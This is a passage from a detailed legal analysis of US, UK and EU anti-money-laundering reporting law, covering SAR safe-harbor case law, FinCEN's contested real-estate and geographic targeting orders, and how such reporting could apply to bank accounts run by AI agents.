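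The same ruling covered a second bank, BankAtlantic, which had noticed "unusual amounts" and "unusual movements" of money and given agents information on about 1,100 accounts. The government seized the accounts and later released 400 to 600 of them because they had no connection with money laundering. The court required a good-faith basis for linking each disclosed account to the suspicious activity. Otherwise, it reasoned, one bad account would let a bank disclose all its accounts. The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to proceed. The trial court later ruled for BankAtlantic, which had argued that it was answering grand jury subpoenas, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Coronado v. BankAtlantic Bancorp, Inc*.

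Two years after *Lopez*, the Second Circuit rejected the good-faith condition in *Lee v. Bankers Trust Company* (1999). Lee, a managing director who had resigned during an inquiry into unclaimed customer money, claimed that the bank had defamed him in a SAR. The judges noted that the statute does not mention good faith and that Congress had dropped it from an earlier draft. They also reasoned that a bank could never prove in court that it had filed a SAR in good faith, because it may not reveal a SAR or even confirm that one exists.

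In 2003, the First Circuit agreed with *Lee* in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico*. The bank had reported a businessman for check kiting, or knowingly writing checks against money that is not there, after he overdrew his account by $300,000. Prosecutors charged him and then dropped the case. The court accepted that some victims of careless or malicious reports would have no remedy against the bank.

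The First Circuit went further in *AER Advisors Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019). Fidelity had reported two clients for manipulating a company's share price. According to FindLaw's summary, the immunity holds even if the report alleged an "objectively impossible" violation. Money Laundering Watch's *First Circuit Confirms Broad Civil Immunity for Filing a SAR* (2019) describes this as consistent with most other federal courts. FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections For Financial Institutions Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*, an advisory on a 2004 Texas case, also describes immunity without a good-faith condition as the majority view. That condition applies mainly in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, according to the National Law Review.

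### A report that mentions only the AI

Suppose an analyst calls the owner of account B, learns that an AI runs the business, checks the invoices and files a SAR. It reads: "We think an AI runs this account. We found no sign of an offence."

In Florida the bank would lose the safe harbor, since its own report shows that it suspected nothing.

In New York or Boston the bank would have a better argument. *Lee* gives immunity for "any statement made in an SAR", so the bank could argue that filing the form was enough. But *Lee*, *Stoutt* and *AER* all involved reports of wrongdoing. The courts were deciding whether the accusation had to be sincere or plausible, and did not have to decide whether a report must contain one. The judges in *Stoutt* relied on the bank having "by any objective test" identified a possible violation. They also started from the statute's wording, and it would be hard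 to find a "possible violation" in a report that rules one out.

Claiming instead that it filed under the SAR subsection would not help the bank much. The First Circuit noted that the regulations then matter, and the SAR rule requires either one of the triggers or a belief in a possible violation.

In most of the country, a bank is safer from lawsuits if its report includes a weak allegation of fraud than if it truthfully says it found nothing wrong. A deliberately false allegation is a federal crime, but "possible fraud" is so vague that few prosecutors would try to prove a bank knew it was false. If banks began voluntarily reporting AI-run businesses, their lawyers would probably advise them to name an offence each time. FinCEN would then receive reports labelling lawful companies as suspected frauds and could not easily tell them apart from actual frauds.

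In the altered version of account B, the bank may have to file a report before the owner explains the AI. The safe harbor covers required reports even if the bank doesn't name a crime. A report filed after her explanation would be voluntary.

| What the bank reports | Where courts require good faith | Where they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Income far above the stated business, with no explanation found | Protected | Protected |
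| Someone using a dead manager's login, with suspected impersonation | Protected | Protected |
| An AI-run business, with an allegation of fraud that the bank does not believe | Not protected | Protected from lawsuits, but may be a crime |
| An AI-run business, with no suspected violation | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Every account that looks AI-run, after finding fraud in one | Only accounts with a good-faith link to the fraud | Doubtful for accounts where the bank alleges nothing |

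The last row is the closest to what someone tracking AI wealth would want. Under *Lopez*, the use of AI by two accounts would be a poor link between them, although a shared device or forged passport would be a good one. An official also couldn't solve the problem by phoning banks and asking for a list, because *Lopez* requires legal authority behind the request. A statute or regulation requiring reports on AI control would provide that authority.

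### What could the customer sue for?

Losing the safe harbor matters only if the customer has a claim against the bank. The most specific claim comes from the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which bars banks from giving a customer's financial records to federal agencies without the customer's authorization, a warrant or another listed ground. Congress passed the act after the Supreme Court held in 1976 that people have no Fourth Amendment expectation of privacy in records held by their bank.

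One exception lets a bank notify an agency that it has information that may be relevant to a possible violation. The bank may give only the name or other identifying details of the person or account and "the nature of any suspected illegal activity". In *Lopez*, the bank exceeded this by handing over the contents of the transfers. The Eleventh Circuit read the exception more broadly in *Miranda de Villalba v. Coutts & Co. (USA) International* (2001), where a bank had allegedly told a prosecutor about an attempt to wire $500,000 out of a frozen account. The court reasoned that the transfer's size made it suspicious, so the amount was part of the activity's "nature". This exception therefore doesn't cover a bank that reports AI control without suspecting illegal activity.

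However, the act protects only individuals and partnerships of five or fewer people. Accounts A, B and C belong to companies, so it doesn't cover them. It would cover a user whose AI runs a business through the user's personal account. That user could recover $100, any actual losses and, if the bank acted wilfully, punitive damages.

A company would have to base a claim on its contract with the bank or on state law. It would struggle to show a loss unless the report led somebody to freeze the account, and a defamation claim would fail if an AI really ran the business. The company would also have to find out about the report. In *Lee*, the judges called it a mystery how the plaintiff knew a SAR existed. In the 2004 Texas case, the court refused to let customers see even a bank's informal communications with the authorities about suspected violations.

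The legal risk of reporting account B is therefore small, but the bank gains nothing from the report and has to pay an analyst to write it.

### Telling other banks

Banks may also share information with each other under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* describes a safe harbor for registered firms that share information to identify or report activities that may involve terrorism or money laundering.

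FinCEN issued a fact sheet on 12 June 2026. According to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026), it confirms that banks may share information in real time and about suspected fraud, without first identifying the proceeds. They may not share a SAR or reveal that one exists. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* stresses that the fact sheet does not change the law. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, wants Congress to write the protection into statute.

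The section doesn't cover a message stating only that an AI runs an account, since AI control is neither laundering nor terrorism. But an AI-run account could still show signs of fraud. The fact sheet's examples of fraud indicators include logins from distant locations and several accounts with similar identifying details. An AI could log in from rented servers in three countries, and fifty companies set up by the same service could have similar details. A bank that suspects fraud on that evidence may share it, even if the companies later prove to be lawful.

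### Britain and the European Union

British law also ties protection to suspicion. Under section 337 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, a report does not breach any duty of confidence if the information made the banker suspect money laundering or gave reasonable grounds for suspicion. Since 2015, a bank that asks the authorities for consent to a suspicious transaction has had immunity from civil claims if it acted in good faith.

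In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, Jayesh Shah claimed that he had lost more than $300 million because HSBC delayed four of his payments in 2006 and 2007 while it reported its suspicions. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank could have to prove at trial that it had really suspected money laundering. HSBC proved this with evidence from the employee who had made the decision, and the High Court dismissed the claim in 2012. The suspicion had to be genuine, but it did not have to be reasonable. That is close to the *Lopez* rule and the opposite of *Lee*, where the judges thought that no bank should have to prove its state of mind.

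If a British bank reported account B and delayed its payment for computing, the bank could not show that it had suspected a crime. The Crime and Courts Act 2013 lets anyone give information to the National Crime Agency for the purposes of the agency's functions without breaching confidence. Those functions concern crime, so the Act would also be a poor fit for a report that mentions no crime.

The EU regulation that applies from July 2027 protects reports made in good faith under its reporting articles, even if the bank did not know precisely which crime was involved or it turns out there was no crime. It does not protect a report that those articles neither require nor describe, such as a report about account B.

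### What a cautious bank would do

A cautious American bank would start by asking the owner who runs the business. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) reports that in September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued a joint statement on how banks can talk to customers about suspicious activity without breaching SAR confidentiality. The bank can ask about the payments as long as it does not reveal any SAR.

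The bank should file a report if the answer leaves the payments unexplained. It should also file if the answer points to a specific breach, such as a listed control person who has no actual control, and the report should name the breach. If the answer is that the owner lets an AI run a lawful business, the bank should update its records and not file.

A bank that wants to report AI-controlled accounts without suspecting a crime could ask its customers for permission in advance. A company can agree to this in its account terms. The Right to Financial Privacy Act makes getting permission from individuals much harder, because an authorization lasts at most three months, the customer can withdraw it, and the bank may not make it a condition of having an account.

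Banks could also send totals, because the act does not restrict information that cannot be traced to a particular customer. For example, a bank could tell FinCEN that it has 4,000 accounts run by AI, holding $60 million in total. FinCEN would learn how fast the sums were growing without learning whose they were.

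## Can the US Treasury declare a whole class of lawful transactions suspicious?

A regulation requiring banks to report AI-run accounts would give banks the legal authority that a voluntary report lacks. FinCEN might be able to issue one without Congress, because it has already issued a similar rule for home purchases. In 2024 it required title companies to report a whole class of purchases, whether or not a particular purchase looked suspicious. One federal court upheld this categorical reporting rule in February 2026, another struck it down a month later, and both cases are on appeal.

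### The rule on home purchases

A home buyer who takes out a mortgage deals with a lender that has to watch for money laundering, but a purchase without a mortgage may not involve such a lender. FinCEN's final rule, published in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), covered homes sold or transferred to a company or trust without a loan from such a lender. The law firm Katten notes that the rule still covered purchases financed by a private lender not subject to anti-money-laundering rules.

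Whoever handled the closing, usually a title company, had to report the property, the payment, the seller and the buyer's beneficial owners. There was no minimum price, though FinCEN exempted some transfers, such as those after a death or divorce. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year, costing $428 million to $690 million in the first year. It had called the report a "streamlined version" of a SAR in its 2024 proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering Regulations for Residential Real Estate Transfers*. Unlike a SAR, the report was not confidential, so a title company could tell the buyer about it.

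This rule would have covered some purchases made with AI-controlled wealth. If the AI in account B spent its first year's savings on a $400,000 house, the title company would have had to report the purchase, but the report would have named the owner, not the AI. Company C might not have been able to buy a house, because FinCEN did not accept incomplete reports and no living manager could have supplied the missing details.

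Title companies had to file from 1 March 2026, and the second court ended the duty on 19 March.

### What the statute allows

FinCEN relied mainly on 31 USC 5318(g)(1), the provision behind the ordinary SAR rules. It lets the Treasury require financial institutions to report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of ...". The statute does not define "suspicious".

The government's second source of authority was section 5318(a)(2), which lets the Treasury make businesses "maintain appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". The procedures must ensure compliance with the BSA or guard against money laundering, terrorist financing or "other forms of illicit finance". The provision does not use the word "suspicious", so if it authorises new reports by itself, FinCEN has much more freedom to require them.

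### The Florida ruling

Fidelity, a large title insurer, sued over the rule. In *Fidelity National Financial, Inc. v. Bessent* (2026), Judge Wendy Berger of the Middle District of Florida adopted a magistrate judge's recommendation and upheld the rule.

Fidelity argued that FinCEN could require reports on suspicious transactions only one at a time. Berger noted that Fidelity had earlier conceded the opposite. She also relied on a newer part of the statute, which requires the Treasury to create streamlined processes for "noncomplex categories of reports" and to ensure that those reports relate to suspicious transactions. The magistrate judge had thought it "incongruous" for Congress to ask for categories of reports but require individual suspicion for almost every report.

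FinCEN then had to show that this class of purchases was suspicious enough. It pointed to its geographic targeting orders, temporary orders that had required title insurers in selected cities to report similar purchases since 2016. About 42% of the purchases reported from 2017 to early 2024 involved a person or company that was already the subject of a SAR. According to a later brief from the rule's opponents, the magistrate judge also reasoned that the purchases were unlike most home sales and fell outside other safeguards.

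Berger held that section 5318(a)(2) independently authorised the rule, because it lists "reporting" among the procedures the Treasury may require. She did not decide how far that power extends, since she thought the rule satisfied both provisions.

She also rejected an argument based on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The rule would cost about $550 million a year, while one rule that the Supreme Court had struck down under the doctrine would, by industry estimates, have raised electricity costs by more than $200 billion.

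### The Texas ruling

A smaller company, Flowers Title, sued in Texas. Its lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation, warned in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that FinCEN's reasoning set "no limit" on which consumer transactions it could make businesses report. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the Eastern District of Texas agreed that the rule went too far and vacated it nationwide in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026).

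Both sides accepted a dictionary definition, under which a transaction is suspicious if it tends to arouse a belief, perhaps on slight evidence, that something is wrong. Kernodle agreed with FinCEN that the agency need not assess each transaction individually, that "suspicious" does not mean "unlawful", and that a rule may cover some legitimate transactions.

FinCEN lost because its evidence was too weak. Kernodle wrote that if a few criminals were enough to make a class suspicious, "nearly every type of transaction imaginable" would qualify. He discounted the 42% figure because it came from places and price ranges that FinCEN had chosen to watch, and because banks may file SARs too readily. Buyers also have ordinary reasons to avoid a mortgage, such as saving interest, and may hold property through a company to limit their legal risk.

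Kernodle read section 5318(a)(2) as granting power over procedures only. He explained that if a shop sells "ice cream, including chocolate and strawberry", people take that to mean chocolate ice cream and strawberry ice cream, so "procedures, including … reporting" means reporting procedures. The government's reading would also have let FinCEN ignore the word "suspicious" in the other provision.

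The two judges were therefore closer on section 5318(g)(1) than their results suggest. Both allowed reporting by category but disagreed about how much proof a category needs. On section 5318(a)(2), they disagreed about the law itself.

Katten describes a third case, *Corley*, in which another Texas court upheld the rule in February. The case concerned only Congress's power over interstate commerce, so it does not help settle what "suspicious" means.

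### The appeals

Fidelity appealed to the Eleventh Circuit in April (*Notice of Appeal*, 2026). The government appealed the Texas ruling to the Fifth Circuit on 11 May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. Neither appeals court appears to have ruled. Until one does, title companies do not have to file reports, but Gesang, Raymond and Graham (2026) warn in *FinCEN Residential Real Estate Rule Is on Hold* that the duty could return.

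The government told the Fifth Circuit in August that Kernodle had "misapplied its own interpretation" of the statute, according to MLex's *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says* (2026). Presumably it argues that he accepted slight evidence as enough and then asked for much more. HousingWire reported that in the Florida case, the government argued that Congress had granted the power to make permanent reporting rules separately from the power to issue temporary targeting orders, so the limits on one do not restrict the other.

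The *Brief of Amici Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues for a stricter rule than Kernodle's, under which FinCEN must show that every transaction in a class is suspicious. In the statute, "suspicious" describes a transaction, and the 1996 SAR rule has always applied to particular transactions. Congress explicitly provided for reports on whole categories elsewhere, as with large cash payments and targeting orders. The Chamber, which represents businesses, adds that the FBI used only 22,805 of the 4.7 million SARs filed in the 2024 fiscal year, about 0.5%, so appearing in a SAR reveals little about a person. If FinCEN wins, the Chamber expects it to move on to whole industries such as crypto platforms and fintech firms.

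The American Land Title Association (2026), the title industry's trade body, disputes FinCEN's evidence. FinCEN said that 61% of 53 federal laundering cases involving homes arose in counties outside its targeting orders. The association replies that this is about 32 cases spread over more than 3,000 counties. It also argues that Congress added the provision on streamlined reports to cut the cost of existing filings, but that FinCEN has used it to create new ones.

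The Chamber's test seems too strict. Almost no class consists entirely of suspicious transactions, so the provision on categories of reports would rarely apply. But the criticism of the 42% figure is strong. Neither judge's opinion gives the comparable figure for other home buyers, and without it nobody can tell whether 42% is high.

### A rule on AI-run accounts

Suppose FinCEN proposed that banks report any account from which an AI makes payments of $5,000 or more without human approval. The rule would have to refer to payments because section 5318(g)(1) covers transactions, and a growing balance is not a transaction. Account A would be exempt because its owner approves the spending. Accounts B and C would be covered, even if their only large payment was a monthly bill for computing.

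Under the Florida reading, FinCEN would first need evidence about AI-run accounts as a class. It has no record of them comparable to the one it had for homes, where eight years of targeting orders had produced 125,212 reports, according to the land title association. It could search existing SARs for mentions of AI agents or collect new data with a temporary order. It would then have to compare the results with data on similar accounts that humans run.

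If FinCEN found 10,000 AI-run business accounts and 300 of them, or 3%, appeared in SARs, against 1% of other small businesses, the risk would be three times as high. But 97% of the accounts would have no reported link to suspicious activity, compared with 58% of the homes. A judge who followed Berger might accept the comparison with other businesses, but the evidence would look much weaker than the evidence Berger had.

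Using the figure as evidence could also be circular. Analysts who find round-the-clock sales and no payroll strange will file SARs on AI-run accounts for those reasons. FinCEN would then cite the SARs as proof that such accounts are suspicious, when they show only that analysts find the accounts unfamiliar. Kernodle raised the same problem when he suggested the 42% might reflect overcautious banks.

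One of the magistrate judge's reasons would not carry over to AI-run accounts either. These accounts are unlike most others, at least for now, but other safeguards still cover them. A home bought without a mortgage may escape a lender's checks, whereas a bank already monitors accounts B and C. FinCEN would have to explain why that monitoring is inadequate even though it works as designed and finds nothing wrong.

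Cost would probably matter less at first. The housing rule's first-year estimate is about $680 a report. If each of the 4,000 companies that Polsia hosts led to one report, the total would be about $2.7 million. One report for each of a million AI-run accounts would bring it closer to $680 million, although banks already have reporting systems and might spend less. A challenger could also argue that tracking AI wealth is a major question because of its political importance, whatever it costs.

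FinCEN would also have to publish a proposal and answer comments. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on a FinCEN order that had lowered the cash-reporting threshold near the Mexican border, because the agency had probably broken federal rulemaking requirements (Welsch 2026, *Ninth Circuit upholds block on FinCEN US-Mexico border cash reporting rule*).

Under the Texas reading, the AI rule would almost certainly fail on today's evidence. Owners have an obvious legitimate reason to let software run a business, since it is cheaper than hiring people. A few frauds by AI agents would not make the whole class of transactions suspicious, just as a few launderers did not make all home purchases suspicious.

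Because Kernodle vacated the housing rule for everyone, FinCEN's win in Florida did not keep it in force. An AI rule would face the same risk. A bank or trade group could sue in Texas, and FinCEN would have to win there as well as everywhere else the rule was challenged.

### Why "lawful" is a problem even in Florida

Berger accepted that a class may include innocent transactions, but she still required the class to be relevant to possible violations of law. FinCEN could say that home purchases without a mortgage sometimes hide drug money. People who want reports on AI-controlled wealth worry instead that an AI may gather money and influence while obeying every law. If FinCEN gave that as its reason, section 5318(g)(1) would not apply, because the reason involves no violation of law.

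FinCEN also could not give one reason for the rule when issuing it and a different one in court. Kernodle quoted the settled principle that courts judge an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. FinCEN would therefore have to justify the rule as a measure against fraud, forged identities or sanctions evasion, and support that with evidence.

If that evidence showed that the fraud came mainly from accounts with invented owners, commenters would ask FinCEN to exempt accounts whose owners the bank had properly identified. FinCEN would then have to grant the exemption or give a good reason for refusing. If it granted the exemption, Account B would be among the first accounts to qualify.

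Section 5318(a)(2) would help the Treasury more, if Berger is right about it, because it doesn't require suspicion. But its purposes are compliance with the BSA and guarding against illicit finance, and lawful earnings are not illicit finance. The compliance purpose is more promising, because FinCEN could argue that reports on accounts without human supervision help it enforce the control test for company accounts.

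This argument works well for account C and for the president who receives $200 a month for her name. It works less well for account B, whose owner arguably satisfies the control test as it stands. FinCEN could change the test to require that a control person actually take part in decisions, and then ask banks to report companies without such a person. Those reports would concern a possible breach of a regulation, so they would also fit section 5318(g)(1). But the company would then be breaking a rule, because FinCEN would have made lawful conduct unlawful.

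FinCEN could also skip the reporting and only require banks to ask whether software can make payments without approval and to keep the answer on file. Even under Kernodle's reading, it can prescribe procedures for collecting information. The table gives a rough estimate of how each option would fare if FinCEN had only the evidence available now.

| Possible rule | Florida reading | Texas reading | Chamber's reading |
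|---|---|---|---|
| Report every AI-run account | Doubtful | No | No |
| Report companies whose named manager does not manage | Probably allowed | Perhaps, if the control test is clear | Perhaps, since each case is a possible violation |
| Ask about AI control and keep the answer | Probably allowed | Perhaps, as a procedure that supports the ownership rule | Perhaps, for the same reason |

Under the last option, the banks would keep the answers. FinCEN would learn about a particular account only if it asked for the record or if the bank found some other reason to report.

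## Could threshold reports or targeted orders do the job without suspicion?

To write a categorical rule under the suspicious-transaction statute, FinCEN would have to show that AI-run accounts are suspicious as a class. Other reports avoid that problem because they don't require suspicion. Banks and shops already send governments tens of millions of reports a year about payments nobody thinks are criminal.

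### Reports that depend on an amount or a border

The oldest American threshold report is the currency transaction report (CTR). Since 1972, banks and other financial firms have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026) describes the form, which includes the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that local, state, federal and foreign police can search. Businesses outside finance, such as car dealers, file a similar report when a customer pays them more than $10,000 in cash.

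Australia and Canada also collect reports on cross-border electronic transfers. The volumes in the table are rough counts of reports, not customers.

| Report | Trigger | Legal basis | Electronic payments? | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | 31 USC 5313 | No | About 20 million |
| US report of cash received in trade | More than $10,000 in cash for goods or services | 31 USC 5331 | No | About 400,000 |
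| Australian international transfer report | A transfer of any size into or out of the country | 2006 Act | Yes | Over 100 million |
| Canadian electronic transfer report | C$10,000 or more into or out of the country | Proceeds of Crime Act | Yes | Over 20 million |
| US geographic targeting order | Set by each order | 31 USC 5326 | Yes, if the order covers them | Varies; the home-purchase orders produced about 16,000 |

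The two American cash reports don't cover accounts A, B and C, which receive only bank transfers. The foreign reports would cover some of the AI's spending. If account B were at an Australian bank and the AI bought its computing from an American provider, the bank would report every payment, even one of $20. A Canadian bank would report nothing, because $5,000 a month is about C$7,000, which is below the reporting threshold. Neither country's report includes who approved the payment, so purchases from account A would look the same as purchases from account B.

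The United States has no permanent requirement to report international bank transfers. Congress authorised one in 2004, and FinCEN proposed one in 2010 but never adopted it. Section 5313 probably doesn't cover these transfers, since it applies to cash and "monetary instruments" such as traveler's checks.

### What a targeting order can demand

Congress created geographic targeting orders (GTOs) in 1988, after launderers learned to keep their transactions below $10,000. Section 5326 lets the Treasury order businesses in a geographic area to report the transactions it describes, at any amount it chooses. The section originally covered cash and similar instruments, but in 2017 Congress replaced those words with "funds", which include bank transfers.

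Before issuing a targeted order, the Treasury must find reasonable grounds to conclude that the extra reports are necessary to carry out the purposes of the BSA or prevent its evasion. It doesn't have to find that the transactions are suspicious. An order lasts at most 180 days, but the Treasury can renew it repeatedly.

The BSA's purposes go beyond catching launderers. Section 5311 includes reports that are "highly useful" in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations and in risk assessments. Congress added a national-security purpose in 2020, but tied it to assessing the risks of laundering, terrorist financing, tax evasion and fraud. FinCEN therefore could not justify an order just by arguing that wealthy AI systems threaten national security. It could more plausibly argue that it needs data to assess how often criminals use AI-run accounts. That argument would also justify reports on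 lawful accounts, because the assessment needs data on both lawful and criminal use.

FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements on Certain Financial Institutions* (2026) requires banks and money transmitters in the two Minnesota counties around Minneapolis and Saint Paul to report transfers abroad of $3,000 or more by customers who give an address in those counties. The order is in force from 11 August 2026 to 6 February 2027 and exempts listed companies, regulated financial firms and some other customers. The Treasury wants to trace money stolen from government benefit programmes, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the reporting as categorical, meaning that no one has to notice anything suspicious.

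The order makes banks report more than they normally record. They must give the recipient's date of birth, phone number and email address, and say whether the money includes payments from a government contract or benefit programme. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the order also covers crypto transfers, and a bank can write "Not Applicable" for the date of birth if the recipient is not a natural person.

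If account B's company were in Minneapolis and paid a Canadian cloud provider $5,000 a month, its bank would have to report each payment. FinCEN would learn the names of the company and the provider, but not that an AI had made the purchase. A new order could replace the question about government money with one about whether a human approved the payment, and could also cover domestic payments. Of the existing American powers, the power to issue these orders most clearly lets the Treasury collect that answer from banks on ordinary transfers without a new statute and without calling the transfers suspicious.

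Geographic limits make targeting orders awkward for this purpose. In 1989, when the Treasury set out how the orders would work, it expected the area covered to range from a few city blocks to a large metropolitan area. An AI-run software company can operate from anywhere, so its owner could move its address outside the area. But more than 200,000 companies share the legal address of one building in Wilmington, Delaware, so an order covering a few city blocks could include many of them if their banks accepted that address.

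### The border orders in court

Two federal appeals courts have ruled against a similarly broad targeting order. In March 2025, FinCEN ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border in Texas and California to report every cash transaction from $200 to $10,000. More than a million people lived in those ZIP codes.

Esperanza Gomez Escobar runs Novedades y Servicios, a shop in San Diego that cashes paychecks and sends remittances. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. Under the order, it would have had to report about 99% of its transactions, or 26,000 to 30,000 a year. The shop estimated that the reports, at 25 minutes each, would take 14 to 17 hours a day, and it usually has one person on duty. The order was in effect there for only a week, but 50% to 60% of the customers she explained it to left. A competitor the order didn't cover was five minutes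 away by car.

A judge blocked the order in the San Diego area, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision on 13 July 2026. The court gave three reasons why the shop would probably win:

- Section 5326 allows only an "order", which in administrative law decides a matter between particular parties. FinCEN had written a general rule for unnamed businesses and called it an order.
- Because it was a rule, FinCEN had to publish a proposal and consider comments first.
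- FinCEN had not considered what compliance would cost.

The government relied on an internal memo to show that FinCEN had considered the costs. The memo was dated "March XX", still had tracked edits, and had blanks where officials should have recorded their approval. When the trial judge asked whether someone had written the memo afterwards to justify the order, the government's lawyer could not explain the missing date. The Ninth Circuit refused to count the memo. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented, but only because he thought the shop had not proved that the order would cause it irreparable harm.

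The Ninth Circuit based its ruling on the failure to consider costs and did not decide whether the $200 figure was reasonable. In May 2025, Judge Fred Biery in San Antonio, Texas, found the figure likely arbitrary and criticised FinCEN for ignoring how cartels would respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A judge in El Paso adopted Biery's reasoning that October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*.

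The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, heard the government's appeal in November 2025, when Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod suggested that the choice of ZIP codes was "random", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025). On 7 December 2026, she and two colleagues upheld the block. "By all appearances, FinCEN simply plucked the number out of thin air," she wrote, as quoted in Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). The panel noted that an internal FinCEN memo listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such shops, neither on the border. It also agreed with the Ninth Circuit that FinCEN had probably needed to invite public comment.

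FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025 and has kept renewing the order. The current version runs until 1 March 2027 and covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). The Institute for Justice, which represents the San Diego shop and businesses in Texas, points out in *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) that FinCEN left out California and Arizona, both in the Ninth Circuit.

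The higher threshold may address some of the criticism of the $200 figure, but not the objection that FinCEN wrote a rule without inviting comments. That objection also applies to the Minnesota order, which covers every bank and money transmitter with an office in two counties. The two appeals courts' rulings don't bind courts in Minnesota, so the order stands unless someone challenges it there and wins.

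### An order addressed to named firms

An order covering every bank that serves AI-run businesses would almost certainly fail under the Ninth Circuit's test, but an order to particular firms might survive. The judges contrasted the border order with a 1991 order that the Treasury sent to a single money remitter after an informant found evidence of wrongdoing and tax investigators searched the business.

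That is closer to what the Treasury planned in 1989. It expected to mail each order to the chief executives of the firms concerned, and to keep it confidential so that criminals would not move to another branch. Section 5326 still makes orders confidential unless the Treasury decides otherwise.

Individual orders suit AI-run accounts better than they suit border shops, because few firms currently advertise accounts that an AI agent can operate. FinCEN could order ten of them, including Meow and the payment processors that AI-run businesses use, to file reports for six months. It would learn a lot about AI earnings at modest cost, and the 180-day limit would matter little for a survey.

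The difficulty is having enough evidence about each firm. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an order's findings must concern the regulated parties, and in its 1991 example investigators suspected the firm itself of wrongdoing. A firm's public advertisement for agent-run accounts is a fact about that firm but not evidence of wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether such a fact is enough. FinCEN would have a stronger case for targeting a firm whose AI-run accounts had already appeared in several fraud investigations, but then the survey would start with the worst accounts and reveal little about lawful ones.

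### FinCEN is collecting less

Apart from its targeting orders, FinCEN has been dropping plans to collect more information. Pape (2026) reports in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* that in October 2026 the agency abandoned a proposed rule on crypto mixers, which combine many users' coins to make them harder to trace. The 2023 proposal would have required financial firms to report crypto transactions involving foreign mixers.

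At the same time, FinCEN dropped a 2020 proposal about self-held wallets, whose users control the private keys themselves, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. The proposal would have required banks and exchanges to report a customer's crypto transactions with these wallets above $10,000. This loss matters more for AI-controlled wealth, because an AI can hold the keys directly. If an AI had paid $12,000 from its own wallet to a supplier's account at an exchange, the exchange would have reported the payment. FinCEN would have received regular reports on money leaving wallets that no bank monitors, though the reports wouldn't have shown which wallets an AI controlled.

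FinCEN also withdrew a 2020 proposal to lower the threshold at which firms collect and pass on identifying details for transfers across US borders, and to apply the requirement to crypto, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The threshold would have fallen from $3,000 to $250. Many purchases by AI agents are below $250, so the change would have captured only some of their spending.

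Some members of Congress also want fewer reports. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), which the House Financial Services Committee sent to the full House in March, would triple the threshold for cash reports to $30,000. It would also raise the SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 for banks and from $2,000 to $3,000 for money services businesses, then adjust all of these amounts for inflation every five years.

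The sponsors have a reasonable point about inflation, since $10,000 in 1972 was worth nearly $80,000 today. The higher SAR floor would make little difference to account B, whose income would pass it in about eight days instead of four. But a legislator who wanted a new report on lawful AI earnings would be asking colleagues to add reporting when the sponsors want to reduce it.

### A threshold report for AI-run accounts

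A report designed for AI-run accounts could follow the Minnesota order in most respects. The bank or payment firm holding the account would file it monthly, leaving out listed companies and regulated financial firms.

The report would apply if software chooses whom to pay or how much, and no human approves the payment. Without the first condition, it would cover any business that pays its staff by standing order.

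The reporting threshold could be $10,000 a month, counting money in and money out separately. Counting only payments out would miss account B, which receives $40,000 but spends $5,000. Applying the threshold to each payment could also miss it, since the company might earn its $40,000 from twenty invoices of $2,000.

The bank would fill in these fields:

- the company's name, tax number and account number;
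- the owner and control person in the bank's records;
- the total received and the total paid out that month;
- who can approve payments: a human every time, a human above some limit, or nobody;
- the date when a human last approved a payment;
- the name of a living person who can stop the software, or "none".

The last field should accept "none" so that FinCEN can count companies like company C. FinCEN treats a partial report under the Minnesota order as a violation and suggests that a bank missing the required details consider declining the transfer. If the AI report required a name, the bank would stop company C's payments, and FinCEN might never hear about the company.

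After the Fifth Circuit's ruling, familiarity is a poor justification for a $10,000 threshold. FinCEN would need to know how AI-run accounts are distributed by size and explain why it chose that amount.

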